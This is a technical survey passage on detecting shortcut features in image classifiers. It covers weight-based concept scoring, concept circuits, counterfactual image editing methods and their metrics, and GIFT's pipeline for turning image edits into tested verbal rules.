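Both of these methods depend on the classifier making mistakes. If every waterbird in the available images is on water, the classifier makes no errors that would reveal the shortcut, so the methods have nothing to explain. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* by examining the classifier's weights. Their method is called BEE, formerly WASP.

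BEE uses a model such as CLIP, which turns pictures and phrases into vectors in the same space, so that a photograph of a lake lies close to the word "lake". BEE adds a single linear layer on top, with one weight vector *w_k* per class, and starts each vector at the embedding of the class's name. During training, the vector for "waterbird" moves away from the word "waterbird" towards whatever helps to predict the label, and researchers can compare its new position directly with words.

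The candidate words come from automatic captions of the training images. A language model and a dictionary database remove those that refer to the classes themselves, such as names of birds. BEE then scores each remaining concept *c_i*, with embedding *M*(*c_i*), for class *k*:

$$s_{k,i} = w_k^{\top} M(c_i) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^{\top} M(c_i)$$

The subtraction removes concepts that are equally close to every class. To decide how many concepts to keep, BEE sorts the scores from high to low, smooths the curve and draws a straight line between its ends. The cut-off is where the curve falls furthest below the line.

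On Waterbirds, BEE named "forest", "bamboo" and "grass" for landbirds and "water", "lake", "boat" and "lifeguard" for waterbirds. On CelebA, it named "hat", "man", "actor", "person", "dark", "large" and "shirt" for non-blond hair, and nothing for blond hair. It found the gender shortcut in a single word, while the patch-based concepts captured only fragments of it. But "dark" is arguably part of what "not blond" means, so the automatic filter doesn't determine which concepts are spurious.

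Păduraru and colleagues also used generated pictures to test some of BEE's findings on ImageNet, including a link between "firemen" and the class "fire truck". The classifier recognised the bird in all 1,000 pictures of a peafowl alone. In 1,000 pictures of firemen with a peafowl, it recognised the bird in 5.3% and predicted "fire truck" in 93.4%, although none of the pictures contained a fire truck. Distraction by the people alone would hardly produce the same wrong answer so often. Other networks trained on ImageNet also did worse on the pictures with firemen. A ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl and the more modern Swin-B 81.5%, which suggests that the correlation comes from the dataset but that networks differ in how much they use it.

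BEE has two main limitations. It can detect only what the captions mention, and a caption writer has little reason to mention a photographer's signature. It also analyses a linear layer on top of a model that links pictures with text, so researchers have to test whether its findings hold for an ordinary classifier trained on the same images, as they did with the peafowl.

### Concept circuits

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, search for shortcuts in the connections between concepts. They study vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. They use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds one layer's activations, while the transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of part of each layer from a small number of active features in that layer and earlier ones. Its learned weights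 therefore indicate how strongly a feature such as "wheels" feeds into a later one such as "school bus". Together, the concepts and their connections form a concept circuit.

To find shortcuts for a class, the researchers pick the late feature with the most influence on that class. For every earlier feature, they measure how strongly it connects to the late feature and how often the two are active in the same images of the class. They treat an earlier feature as a likely shortcut if the connection is strong but the two are rarely active together. In a network trained on ImageNet, this method flagged "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. Earlier researchers had identified both as shortcuts by other means.

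The images for this count come from three datasets, to avoid repeating the bias of one. This is essential because the rule works only if the shortcut is rare in the images counted. Grass is in most photographs of cows, so if a classifier relied on it, grass would have a strong connection to the class and co-occur with it often, and Chen and colleagues would classify it as a "causal" concept. Their method is therefore poorly suited to shortcuts that accompany nearly all members of a class. It is better suited to features that most members lack, such as graffiti.

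Chen and colleagues also warn that the raw connection between two features can be large merely because their directions overlap, even if the features are hardly ever active together. To reduce this interference, they multiply each connection by how often the two features are active at once. When they disabled the ten features with the strongest adjusted connections for each of 50 classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, compared with 48% when they chose features by raw connections. So the adjusted connections do identify features that matter. But interference would also produce strong connections between features that rarely occur together, and the researchers illustrate their shortcut rule with only two classes. They acknowledge that the circuits don't fully capture causal relations and that people still have to interpret the features. To establish that a network relies on graffiti,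 someone would have to add it to pictures of freight cars, or remove it, and see whether the network's answer changes.

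## Editing an image until the classifier changes its decision

Editing pictures by hand, as with the graffiti, can only test a shortcut that someone already suspects. Counterfactual methods can find unsuspected shortcuts by automatically searching for a small edit to a photograph that changes the classifier's answer. The edited photograph is called a counterfactual image. If removing the glasses from a face changes the answer from "old" to "young", glasses are a candidate shortcut.

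The edit has to be small, because replacing the photograph with one of another person would also change the decision but explain nothing. The edited image also has to look realistic, and this requirement causes most of the difficulty.

### The search and its objective

Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, build up the objective in stages. Let *x* be the original image, *M* the classifier and *y'* the answer the search is aiming for. The simplest version looks for the edited image *x'* that minimises

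$$L_{\text{decision}}(M(x'),\, y') + \lambda\, L_{\text{dist}}(x,\, x')$$

The first term is small when the classifier gives *y'* a high probability. The second grows as the edited image moves away from the original, and λ sets its weight. If λ is too large, the edited image stays so close to the original that the classifier's decision often doesn't change, and if λ is too small, the search changes the image far more than necessary.

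This formula doesn't require the edited image to look realistic. Suppose a classifier scores a 512 × 256 image by adding up its 393,216 colour values, each between 0 and 1 and multiplied by a weight of plus or minus 0.001. Shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds about 3.9, enough to raise the probability of "move forward" from 12% to 87%, but nobody would see the difference. Real networks are more complicated but have the same weakness, and researchers call such an invisible change an adversarial perturbation. It shows that the classifier is fragile, but it isn't evidence that the classifier relies on traffic lights or glasses.

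The usual remedy is to search through a generative model, a network *G* that has learned to turn a short list of numbers *z*, the latent code, into a picture like those it was trained on. The search now adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

$$\min_{z'}\ L_{\text{decision}}(M(G(z')),\, y') + \lambda\, L_{\text{dist}}(z,\, z')$$

Here *z* is the code that rebuilds the original photograph. A code has far fewer numbers than an image has pixels, and changing one number changes many pixels together, in ways that occur in the training photographs. *G* does not normally produce faint noise spread over the whole picture, so to change the classifier's decision, the search has to make a change that a person can see, such as turning a traffic light green or smoothing out a wrinkle.

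### Changing how parts of a scene look

STEEX was the first of these methods to work on street scenes. One network makes a map of the scene by assigning every pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree. Another computes a separate code for the appearance of each class, and the generator rebuilds the scene from the map and the codes. The search then adjusts the codes for 100 steps while keeping the map fixed.

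STEEX can therefore change colours, textures and lighting, but it can't move, add or remove anything. All the cars in a scene share one code, so it tends to restyle every car even when only one matters. It also needs the classifier's gradients, which measure how each small change would affect the answer, so only someone with access to the classifier's internals can use it. Training the generator took 10,000 images with hand-labelled regions.

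Within those limits, the method changed the decision on more than 99.5% of images for each of the five classifiers that Jacob and colleagues tested. For a classifier that chose between moving forward and stopping, the edits mostly altered traffic lights and the brake lights of cars ahead. A user can also restrict the search to one kind of region. When the researchers allowed only buildings to change, adding green or red gleams to the façades was enough to change some decisions, which is undesirable in a driving system.

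### Moving the objects

A car's position often matters more than its colour. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, therefore use a generator that represents a scene as 40 "blobs". Each blob *k* has five spatial numbers φ<sub>k</sub> (two for its position, and one each for size, aspect ratio and rotation) and a list of numbers ψ<sub>k</sub> for its appearance. A blob whose size falls to zero or below disappears, so the search can remove objects or bring in new ones. The generator learned to divide scenes this way without any labelled regions. The distance term adds up the changes blob by blob:

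$$L_{\text{dist}} = \sum_{k=1}^{40} \big( \|\varphi'_k - \varphi_k\|_1 + \|\psi'_k - \psi_k\|_1 \big)$$

STEEX squares its differences, so tiny changes add almost nothing to the penalty. OCTET uses absolute values, which penalize even tiny changes in proportion to their size, so the search tends to leave most blobs unchanged.

In some of OCTET's edits, moving parked cars closer to the road made the classifier rule out going left, as did painting a double line. In another scene, switching on the brake lights of a car other than the one directly ahead changed the decision to "stop", which the researchers had not expected. In a user study, people who saw OCTET's images were better at noticing a flaw planted in a driving classifier.

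Like STEEX, OCTET needs gradients. Its weak point is that it must first rebuild the photograph from blobs, which it can only do approximately. Zemni and colleagues add a loss term that keeps the classifier's features for the rebuilt scene close to those for the original. Without this term, the classifier's decision could change before the search edited anything.

### Filtering an attack through a diffusion model

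ACE, from Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, goes back to searching pixels but puts a filter in front of the classifier. The filter is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. At each step, ACE adds a little noise to the edited image, lets the diffusion model clean it, and only then runs the classifier. With *F* for this filter, it minimises

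$$L_{\text{class}}(F(x');\, y') + \lambda\, d(x',\, x)$$

Denoising the image also removes faint adversarial patterns, so the search has to make changes large enough to remain. ACE then marks the areas that changed most, redraws them with the diffusion model, and restores the original image everywhere else.

ACE can in principle change anything visible, but it adds little enough noise to preserve the scene's overall structure. In street scenes it mostly makes small edits, such as recolouring a red light. It also needs the classifier's gradients. It did much worse on ImageNet, where the version whose edits are most localized changed the classifier's decision for only 47% of images when turning zebras into sorrel horses and the reverse. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that those decisions depend on many factors at once, including the surroundings.

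### Using only the classifier's answers

Companies often let outsiders send images to a model and see its answers, but not its inner workings. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) introduces TIME, a method designed for this case. TIME uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text.

TIME first sorts images by the classifier's prediction. For each group, it adds an invented word to Stable Diffusion's vocabulary and adjusts the word's numerical representation until prompts containing it help to reproduce that group's images. To explain a "stop" decision, TIME works backwards from the photograph to the noise that would generate it with the word for "stop" in the prompt, then regenerates the picture from that noise using the word for "forward". Learning the words takes hours, whereas the earlier methods needed days to train a generator.

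A drawback of this design is that the word for "stop" can encode anything common in the images that the classifier labels "stop", including properties that the classifier ignores. If those images tend to be darker, TIME may brighten the scene even if brightness did not affect the decision.

Jeanneret and colleagues compared the methods on BDD100K with a classifier that chose between moving forward and stopping. They used five measures:

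- **Flip rate:** the share of images for which the edit produced the intended answer.
- **FID (Fréchet inception distance):** how far the edited images differ from the originals as a set, according to features computed by another network. Lower is better.
- **sFID:** the same distance, computed between edited images from one half of the data and originals from the other half, so that no picture counts as realistic merely for resembling its own original.
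- **S³:** how similar each edited image is to its own original, according to a network trained without labels. Identical images score 1.
- **COUT:** how readily the answer changes as the original gradually turns into the edited image. Higher is better.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | sFID | S³ | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 99.5% | 58.8 | – | – | – |
| DiME | 90.5% | 7.94 | 11.40 | 0.946 | 0.244 |
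| ACE, absolute differences | 99.9% | 1.02 | 6.25 | 0.997 | 0.745 |
| ACE, squared differences | 99.9% | 1.56 | 6.53 | 0.995 | 0.788 |
| TIME | 81.8% | 51.5 | 76.18 | 0.765 | 0.149 |

DiME is an earlier method by the same group, which uses the classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model as it generates the picture.

TIME failed to change nearly one decision in five, and when it succeeded, it altered most of the scene. Some of its edits were still informative. In one, the red lights disappeared, motion blur appeared, and the decision changed from "stop" to "forward". But a person can't tell which change mattered when almost everything in a street has changed slightly.

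The gap in FID is a limited measure of the quality of the edits because ACE's final step copies back most of the original pixels, which makes its images look realistic almost automatically. In a test on smiling faces, ACE's FID rose from 3.2 to 26.1 without that step, while TIME's was 11.0. But a user looking for shortcuts wants the rest of the picture left alone, so TIME's low S³ is a more serious problem than its higher FID.

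### Newer methods

Methods with access to gradients have since become faster and more precise. MaskDiME (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recalculates at every step which pixels affect the classifier most. In street scenes, it edits about the top 10% of pixels. It changed 100% of the decisions on both BDD100K and BDD-OIA, with an S³ of 0.99, and ran more than 30 times faster than DiME.

Two further methods from the same university are faster than MaskDiME. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edits the image repeatedly at one fixed noise level and stops once the target answer is probable enough, which makes it about three times faster. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works in a compressed latent space. When the classifier's gradient opposes the generator's movement towards a natural image, CLEAR weakens only the opposing part of the gradient. It changed 99.6% of decisions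 about smiling and all decisions about age on CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA.

There are no published results for FiRe or CLEAR on driving, and their design may not suit it. Both confine the visible edit to a single connected patch, chosen from a heat map. If a decision changes only when a traffic light turns green and the brake lights of a car elsewhere in the scene go off, one small patch can't show both changes.

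### From one image to many

All these methods explain one decision at a time. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) looked for a single edit that works on a whole dataset, using only the classifier's outputs. Their generator represents an image's content with one code, typically 512 numbers long, and details such as stray hairs with another.

They take one source image, shift its code randomly many times, generate the resulting pictures and record the classifier's score for each. A small network learns to predict from the code both this score and how different the picture looks from the source. Because the researchers built this small network themselves, they can compute its gradient, which gives a direction *d* in the space of codes. For any other image with code *z*, they generate pictures from

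$$z' = z + \alpha d$$

for a range of values of α and keep the best one.

A direction found from one face changed a smile classifier's decision for 97.5% of CelebA-HQ images and an age classifier's decision for 96.0%. The corresponding figures for TIME were 97.1% and 89.9%. On chest X-rays, the decision changed for 75% to 91% of images, depending on the finding.

Such a direction changes the classifier's decision across images, but it doesn't correspond to a single concept that the classifier relies on. The same "age" direction changed the skin and mouth of one woman and the upper lip of two men. When Sobieski and Biecek started from five different source images, they got directions with almost the same flip rate, about 96%, that altered faces in visibly different ways. The edits for age also changed 4.5 facial attributes on average, compared with 1.5 for the more local version of ACE.

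*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) builds a global explanation from a separate counterfactual for each image. It uses a set of labelled image descriptors to measure what changed in each image, then combines the results over many images. This can show which attributes change most often, if the descriptors include them.

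### Whether a counterfactual is faithful by construction

A counterfactual image has an advantage over a heat map or a concept vector because the edit actually changes the classifier's decision. This doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful, because the explanation attributes the change to one visible difference between the original and edited images, which may also differ in other ways.

An invisible difference may change the classifier's decision even when the search goes through a generative model. To test for this, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, trained a second network, starting from different random weights, to imitate the classifier. An edit to an attribute that the classifier relies on should usually change the second network's decision too, while an edit that exploits a quirk of the classifier's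 weights usually won't.

For smiling, 98% of ACE's successful edits also worked on the imitation. For blond hair the figure was 80%, and for DiME it was 64%. The researchers then planted a shortcut by adding something like a copyright tag to the photographs so that it correlated with smiling. DiME changed this classifier's answer for 88.5% of images, but only 12.4% of those edits, or about 11% of all images, also worked on the imitation. A high flip rate is therefore weak evidence that the edits are meaningful.

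These figures may be too harsh, since an imitation can miss some of what the original classifier does. The test also suits the researchers' own method, SCE, which searches on a smoothed imitation of the classifier. All of SCE's successful edits passed in the experiment with the tag. Even so, the differences between tasks are too large to ignore.

Visible edits can be ambiguous as well. In one of STEEX's street scenes, the traffic light turned green and the brake lights of the car ahead went off, and the decision changed to "move forward". To find out which edit mattered, someone has to make each one separately:

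| Green light only | Brake lights off only | What the decision depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Doesn't change | The traffic light was enough, and the brake lights were not |
| Doesn't change | Changes | The brake lights were enough, and the traffic light was not |
| Changes | Changes | Either was enough |
| Doesn't change | Doesn't change | Both had to change |

Jacob and colleagues ran the first of these tests by letting only the traffic light change. The decision still became "move forward", even though a stopped car was blocking the way. This rules out the second and fourth rows and reveals a possible safety problem that the original counterfactual did not show. Ten differences instead of two would give 1,023 combinations to try, which is why Delzer and Bender recommend changing only one concept per image where possible.

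One clean edit can still mislead, because a classifier may have several ways of reaching the same answer and the search returns only the edit with the smallest distance from the original image. Which edit that is depends on how distance is measured. With the same classifier, ACE makes small local edits when it adds up absolute differences and broader ones when it adds up squares. SCE finds further edits by blocking each one it has found and searching again. For a classifier of blond hair, one edit that changed the answer darkened the hair, and another altered features associated with gender, for example by adding a beard. Someone who saw only the first edit would have concluded that the classifier was working as intended.

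The generator adds its own biases, because it learned from photographs in which some attributes occur together and may change them together. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a generator that adds grey hair whenever it makes a face older. Moustaches in CelebA are a more extreme case. They almost never appear without the label "male", so a generator trained on CelebA has hardly any examples from which to learn to add a moustache to a woman's face without making the rest of the face more masculine. If an edit does both and the classifier changes its decision, either could be the cause.

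Some researchers consider it a virtue when edits follow correlations in the training data. CD, a common measure for face counterfactuals, checks for this consistency, which Guo and colleagues regard as a sign of plausibility. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, let users switch named concepts on and off, but their method also preserves correlations between features. This makes the pictures believable, but it is a drawback when the purpose is to separate the effect of glasses from that of age, because the most informative picture may be of a kind that the training data rarely contain. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) also warns that a highly realistic image can obscure the evidence the classifier used.

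Even a slight side effect of an edit can change the decision if the classifier's score was already close to the threshold. Suppose the classifier narrowly labels a face "young", and a generator adds glasses but also ages the skin a little. The ageing may change the decision, although anyone comparing the two pictures would attribute the change to the glasses. The 2025 framework reduces this risk by training its generator with separate classifiers for attributes such as youth and grey hair, so that the generator learns to change one without the other. This protects only against mix-ups between the attributes included in training. Another simple check is to have the generator rebuild the photograph with no edit. If the decision still changes, the change can't be attributed to the glasses.

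## Turning image edits into sentences and testing them

A pattern across a hundred counterfactual images might establish why a classifier changed its decision, whereas a single image seldom does. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) looks for such patterns, describes them in words and tests them on the classifier. It outputs a list of rules such as "class 1 contains a red metal object", each with a measure of how much the classifier depends on the concept.

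### The four stages

Suppose a classifier answers 1 whenever a scene contains a red metal object, and nobody has told GIFT so. The method proceeds as follows.

1. A counterfactual method edits each of a hundred or so images until the classifier changes its answer. Zablocki and colleagues used OCTET for scenes with several objects and ACE for faces.
2. A captioning model compares the two images in each pair and describes the differences, for example "the red metal ball became brown".
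3. A language model reads all the descriptions, each marked with the change in the answer ("from class 0 to class 1"), and proposes general rules that would account for them. It sees neither the images nor the classifier.
4. A question-answering model sorts a set of validation images by whether they contain the concept in a proposed rule. An image editor adds the concept where it is missing and removes it where it is present, and the classifier then classifies the edited images.

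The prompt in the third stage calls the classes 0 and 1 instead of naming them, so the language model cannot propose wrinkles just because a class is called "old". The model has to combine many pairs because each one is ambiguous. If a red metal ball turns brown in one pair, the classifier may be responding to red objects, red metal objects or brown objects. If a red metal cube disappears in another pair, brown is no longer a good explanation.

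Each stage can introduce errors:

| Stage | Errors it can add | What can catch them |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | Irrelevant changes next to the one that mattered | The language model, which looks for changes that recur, and then the tests |
| Descriptions | Vague wording and differences that aren't in the images | The language model, if the mistakes vary from pair to pair, and then the tests |
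| Proposed rules | Invented rules, and rules that are too broad or too narrow | The tests |
| Tests | Wrong judgements about whether a concept is present, failed edits and side effects of edits | No later stage, only a person who inspects the edited images |

The later stages can reject a false rule but cannot recover a true one that an earlier stage missed. For example, ACE cannot move a car, so its image pairs would never show that a car's position matters. Zablocki and colleagues therefore recommend prompting the language model for many rules, since the tests can discard the bad ones. A user can also add rules by hand or combine rules already on the list.

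### The correlation filter

Editing images is slow, so GIFT first checks whether each concept is even correlated with the classifier's answers. This requires only the question-answering model. For a concept *c* and the classifier's answer *y*, the filter computes what Zablocki and colleagues call directed information (DI):

$$\text{DI}(c, y) = \frac{I(c;\, y)}{H(c)}$$

The entropy *H*(*c*) measures, in bits, how uncertain it is whether an image contains the concept. The mutual information *I*(*c*; *y*) is how much knowing the classifier's answer reduces that uncertainty. DI is 0 if the concept and the answer are unrelated, and 1 if the answer always reveals whether an image contains the concept.

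In an example with 100 images, the classifier puts 50 in each class. The concept is present in 40 images, 30 in class 1 and 10 in class 0. Without the classifier's answer, the uncertainty about whether an image contains the concept is 0.971 bits. It is still 0.971 bits within class 1, but only 0.722 bits within class 0. The two classes average 0.846 bits, so the mutual information is 0.971 − 0.846 = 0.125 bits, and DI is 0.125 / 0.971, or about 13%.

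For faces and driving, Zablocki and colleagues tested only concepts with a DI of at least 15%, so they would have dropped this one. The filter can also pass a concept the classifier doesn't use, if that concept usually appears with one the classifier uses.

### Measuring the effect of adding or removing a concept

Suppose the researchers test the concept anyway, and the edits change the classifier's answers like this:

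| Edit | Images | Answer changes from 1 to 0 | Answer changes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the concept | 40 | 12 | 2 |
| Add the concept | 60 | 1 | 9 |

GIFT summarises such results with two numbers. The probability of necessary and sufficient cause (PNS) for a class *y* is the share of images that the classifier puts in *y* with the concept and elsewhere without it. Write *M*(*x*) for the classifier's answer, *X*₁ for the images that contain the concept and *X*₀ for those that don't, and *x*⁻ᶜ and *x*⁺ᶜ for an image after the editor has removed or added it. If *N* is the total number of images, the estimate is

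$$\text{PNS}_{c,y} = \frac{1}{N}\Big( \#\{x \in X_1 : M(x) = y,\ M(x^{-c}) \neq y\} + \#\{x \in X_0 : M(x) \neq y,\ M(x^{+c}) = y\} \Big)$$

where # stands for the number of images in a set. For class 1, the relevant images are the 12 that left the class when the concept disappeared and the 9 that joined it when the concept appeared, so PNS is 21%. For class 0, they are the 2 that left class 0 on removal and the 1 that joined it on addition, which gives 3%.

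The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average change in the answer, counted as 0 or 1, when the concept goes from absent to present:

$$\text{CaCE}_c = \frac{1}{N}\Big( \sum_{x \in X_1} \big[M(x) - M(x^{-c})\big] + \sum_{x \in X_0} \big[M(x^{+c}) - M(x)\big] \Big)$$

In this example, CaCE is (12 − 2 + 9 − 1) / 100 = 18%. With two classes, CaCE always equals PNS for class 1 minus PNS for class 0, which here is 21% − 3% = 18%.

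The gap between PNS for class 1 and CaCE is therefore the share of images in which the concept favours class 0. In the example, the concept favours class 1 in 21 images and class 0 in 3. With no gap, every effect would favour class 1, as one would expect if the classifier's actual rule were "contains the concept". If glasses changed the prediction to "old" for 30% of faces and to "young" for another 30%, CaCE would be zero, and someone who saw only CaCE would conclude that glasses didn't matter, even though they determined the prediction for 60% of the faces.

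PNS also depends on how the images were divided before editing. Ten images with the concept were already in class 0, and 20 without it were already in class 1. None of these 30 could count towards PNS for class 1, so its maximum was 70%. Removing the concept changed the predicted class for 12 of the 30 remaining images that had it, and adding it changed the predicted class for 9 of the 40 that lacked it. The concept was therefore necessary for class 1 more often than it was sufficient, which the overall PNS of 21% doesn't show.

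### Recovering hidden rules in synthetic scenes

Zablocki and colleagues ran a controlled test of GIFT on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes showing simple objects of various shapes, colours and materials on a plain background. They chose six rules, such as "contains a purple object" and "contains a yellow rubber object", and trained a ResNet-34 and a vision transformer on each. The 12 classifiers were 96.3% to 99.3% accurate on validation images, so the researchers knew what GIFT should find.

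The correct rule came out on top for 11 of the 12. The transformer trained to recognise red metal objects gives a good picture of how the tests separate candidates:

| Proposed rule: class 1 contains a … | PNS | CaCE | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| red metal object | 70.7% | 70.7% | 63.2% |
| red object | 43.9% | 43.4% | 40.1% |
| metal object | 14.1% | 12.6% | 0.3% |
| cube | 13.6% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| sphere | 11.1% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
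| rubber object | 10.6% | 8.6% | 1.3% |

GIFT failed on the ResNet trained on the same rule. The language model proposed "red object", with a PNS of 43.9%, and "metal object", with 13.6%, but never combined them. When a person tried the combination, both CaCE and PNS rose to 61.6%. The 15% cut-off would have discarded "metal object", half of the right answer, because its DI was only 3.6%, but on CLEVR the researchers measured the effect of every candidate regardless of DI. They also tried having a language model refine the rules by itself, using the test scores as feedback, but the first experiments were unsatisfactory.

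PNS and CaCE differed by at most half a percentage point for the correct rules, and by at most one point for rules that were too specific, such as "cyan cube" for a classifier of cyan objects. But a rule can have a small gap without being correct. For one of the metal classifiers, "red object" also had a gap of half a point, but its CaCE was only 8.6%.

Some of the 11 successes were more convincing than others. For two classifiers, the language model proposed only one rule each, so there was nothing to rank. For the transformer trained on metal objects, the correct rule had a PNS of 37.4% and "red metal object" had 36.9%, a difference of about one image out of the roughly 200 used.

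The absolute scores are harder to trust than the ranking. If a classifier followed its rule perfectly and every edit worked, PNS would be 100%, but the correct rules scored between 24% and 72%. The ResNet trained on metal objects scored lowest, at 24.2%. Its DI was 88.9%, so the question-answering model and the classifier mostly agreed on which scenes contained metal, and the low PNS probably came from the edits. A scene can contain several metal objects, and removing only some of them shouldn't change the classifier's answer.

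Irrelevant concepts scored well above zero. "Cube" had a PNS of 13.6% in the table, although shape has nothing to do with being red and metallic. Some of the cubes that the editor removed or added may have been red metal ones. A low score is therefore weak evidence for or against a concept's influence on the classifier. This limits what can be concluded from the single-digit scores that GIFT gave to most concepts in an age classifier.

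CLEVR was also an easy setting. Zablocki and colleagues used an editor adapted to CLEVR scenes and a captioning model trained to describe changes in them. The captioning model couldn't describe changes in shape or size, so they tested only rules about colour and material. They took their starting images directly from OCTET's generator, which avoided the difficult step of rebuilding a given picture from blobs. Under these conditions, two or three pairs were sometimes enough for the language model to propose the correct rule. GIFT needed at least 20 pairs to find a planted shortcut involving cars in the left lane in a driving classifier, because the descriptions were noisier.

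### Why the descriptions have to compare the images

Zablocki and colleagues repeated the CLEVR experiment with a separate caption for each image instead of a description of the change. The language model then had to work out what distinguished the captions of one class from those of the other. It proposed the correct rule for only 4 of the 12 classifiers, those trained on purple objects and on metal ones. For cyan objects, its proposals included "blue sphere" and "gray sphere", and for one of the rubber classifiers they included "metal object".

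A caption mentions what is prominent in an image, and an ordinary scene contains many objects irrelevant to the classifier's decision. Captions of two nearly identical scenes may describe different objects or leave out the one that changed. Comparing the two images directly removes everything they share, leaving roughly what the counterfactual method had to change.

The drop probably overstates how much comparing the images helps, because the separate captions also came from a different, general-purpose model. Some of the wrong colours may be that model's mistakes. But for the driving classifier, the change descriptions also came from a general-purpose model, and using separate captions instead still made GIFT miss the planted shortcut.

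### Explaining classifiers in words with less machinery

GIFT needs the classifier's gradients, a collection of images and several other models, and its counterfactual search has to run separately for each image. Later methods also explain classifiers in words, but without some of these requirements.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses no training data. It adjusts the prompts of a text-to-image model until the generated images strongly activate one of the classifier's classes, then has a language model write a report on the patterns and biases behind that class. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026) introduces TEXTER, which explains single decisions. It isolates the internal features that matter most to a decision, generates a "concept image" that displays them, and finds matching phrases in CLIP's shared image-text space.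 *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) presents FaithTrace, which scores phrases by their effect on the classifier. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) presents DeX, which removes a concept from an image's embedding without changing the image itself.

| Method | What it explains | What it needs | What connects the words to the classifier |
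|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT | The whole classifier | Images, gradients and an image editor | Adding or removing the concept in images changes the answer |
| DEXTER | A class | A text-to-image model, but no training data | The pictures it describes strongly activate the class |
| TEXTER | One decision | The classifier's internal features and CLIP | It selects the important features before looking for words |
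| FaithTrace | One decision | Internal features, gradients, CLIP, training images and candidate phrases | Moving the activations towards the phrase raises the class score |
| DeX | One decision | A classifier that works on joint image-text embeddings, but no further training | Subtracting the phrase from the embedding changes the answer |

DEXTER's report interprets pictures and is connected to the classifier only through them. A picture that strongly activates "old" may also contain things the classifier ignores, and the report may mention them. Someone would still have to test the report's statements by changing one property of an image at a time.

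TEXTER has a similar weakness in its last step, according to Yamauchi and colleagues. CLIP finds phrases that fit a picture, whether or not the classifier relies on what they describe. When a classifier recognised a brambling, a kind of finch, TEXTER's explanation drew on the seeds on the ground, a detail that would fit many birds. FaithTrace produced "orange mottled plumage", which is much more specific to the species.

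FaithTrace starts by fitting a linear map *A* from the classifier's activations *a* to CLIP's space. It can then calculate how similar an image is to any phrase *t*, and in which direction the activations would have to move to become more similar. The influence of the phrase on class *k* is the rate at which the class score *h_k* rises in that direction:

$$v_t = \nabla_a\, \text{sim}(A(a),\, t), \qquad \text{influence} = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot \frac{v_t}{\|v_t\|}$$

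This is the directional derivative used in TCAV, except that a phrase defines the concept instead of example pictures. Unlike the TCAV score, it keeps the size of the effect as well as its sign.

For a ResNet-50, TEXTER's top phrase had a negative influence on the class it was supposed to explain in 25.4% of cases, compared with 3.6% for FaithTrace. This is a weak test of FaithTrace, which selects its phrases using the same score. The result is more informative about TEXTER, but only if the directions accurately represent the phrases. A direction for "birdseed" contains whatever CLIP and the linear map associate with birdseed, possibly including birds. Yamauchi and colleagues also measured the effect of larger steps, which is better than relying on an infinitesimal one, but they took those steps along the same directions.

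They reasonably object to another common test, which hides the part of the image that an explanation mentions and checks whether the class score falls. Hiding a snake removes both "snake body" and "scaly texture", so the test can't show which mattered. Editing the image could in principle separate them, for instance by giving the snake smooth skin.

Baia and Cavallaro applied DeX, a more direct method, to classifiers that judge whether a photograph is private or public. One model describes the photograph, another reduces the description to tags such as "woman" and "romantic moment", and DeX tries every combination of up to three tags. For each combination, it subtracts the text embedding of a neutral phrase such as "a photo of object" from that of the combination, scales the result to length 1, and subtracts it from the image's embedding. If the classifier's answer changes, the combination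 is a possible explanation. DeX then selects up to three explanations that differ from one another and balance a small change to the embedding well against a confident new answer.

Baia and Cavallaro measure validity, the share of correctly classified private images for which at least one subtraction changes the classification, and feasibility, the share of tags in the explanations that an image tagger also finds in the photograph. Neither measure shows whether the subtraction removed only the named concept. When they subtracted "baby" from an image, its similarity to "one year old" also fell, while its similarity to unrelated concepts hardly changed. This overlap is harmless for near-synonyms, but if the embedding model associates glasses with age, subtracting "glasses" may also remove some information about age, and DeX produces no picture in which a person could notice this.

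### When the editor changes more than it should

GIFT does produce pictures, but its tests depend on a similar assumption. In the 2026 journal version, Zablocki and colleagues write that the last stage ensures the explanations remain faithful to the classifier. This is true only if the editor changes the named concept without changing anything else that affects the classifier's output. They acknowledged in the earlier version that image editing assumes other concepts stay "relatively undisturbed".

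The editor can distort the scores in two ways. If it doesn't make the requested change, the classifier's answer usually stays the same and the effect looks too small, as it probably did for the metal objects. If it makes the change but also alters something else, the effect can look too large or too small. Suppose that in the example with 100 images, 5 of the 9 images that moved to class 1 did so because the editor also darkened the scene. Without that side effect, PNS would be 16% instead of 21%, but we couldn't tell this from the scores.

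Repeating the test on more images doesn't help if the side effect is systematic. Image editors can learn correlations from their training photographs, just as counterfactual generators do. If the generator, the editor and the classifier all associate glasses with older skin, the tests can confirm the wrong rule.

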